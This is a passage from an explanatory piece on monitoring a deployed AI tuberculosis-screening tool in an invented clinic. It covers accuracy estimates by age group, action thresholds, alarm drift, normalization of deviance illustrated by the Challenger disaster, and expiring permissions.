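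CUBICS gives results that are easier to use, since people can follow an instruction like "do not use in fog at dawn". But the results also need interpretation. Suppose the tool found all 12 of the clinic's cases in people under 60 and six of the seven in older people. The estimates would be 93% and 78%. The second is below the required 85% only because of one miss, and it has an uncertainty of 0.22. The sensible response is to collect more cases from older people, but a manager who saw only "78%" might ban the tool for them.

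Herd, Heinemann and colleagues expect fleet operators and safety managers to use such updates to trigger actions, such as escalating a problem when disbelief passes a set level. They suggest acting only after a drop has lasted for a minimum period, to prevent constant switching between use and restriction. That delay is reasonable for a slow decline, but the clinic would still need a rule for stopping at once after a sudden failure.

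Neither paper tested whether people make better decisions with these figures. Specialists would have to choose the windows, situations and action levels in advance. The operator could then receive a short message with the action and the reason, such as "Stop using the tool for patients over 60. It missed four of the last ten with tuberculosis." The message would contain much of what Zheng and colleagues think operators need to know, including why the system intervened and which assumption failed.

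### Pressure to continue

People may not act even on a clear signal. By the third month, the invented clinic has a waiting list, the second reading costs money, and the tool has usually been right. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits can conflict with operational needs and fast procurement. A clinic that wants to screen teenagers before an outbreak spreads might have a good reason, but it would face a similar conflict.

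The space shuttle Challenger disaster is an example of people gradually accepting a warning sign. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the recommendation after NASA challenged it, the launch went ahead, and the seven people on board died.

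Alarm counts can drift in the same way. If alarms rise by a tenth every month and the clinic always compares them with the month before, no month looks unusual, but after a year there are more than three times as many. The clinic should compare each week with a fixed baseline instead. Its threshold of 36 alarms is already four and a half times the eight that would be normal among 160 adults, and is justified only because the trial is checking the tool against sputum results. If the trial ends early, the clinic has to withdraw that threshold too.

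Raising the detector's threshold to get rid of annoying alarms may be the right decision, but it changes a safeguard in the assurance argument, so it should need the same approval as any other change. The log should record who asked for it and what evidence they had.

Limits can also include an expiry date. If nobody reviews the clinic's decision within three months, permission to use the tool lapses and staff return to the fallback. The prospect of losing the tool gives a busy manager a much stronger incentive to do the review than a reminder would.
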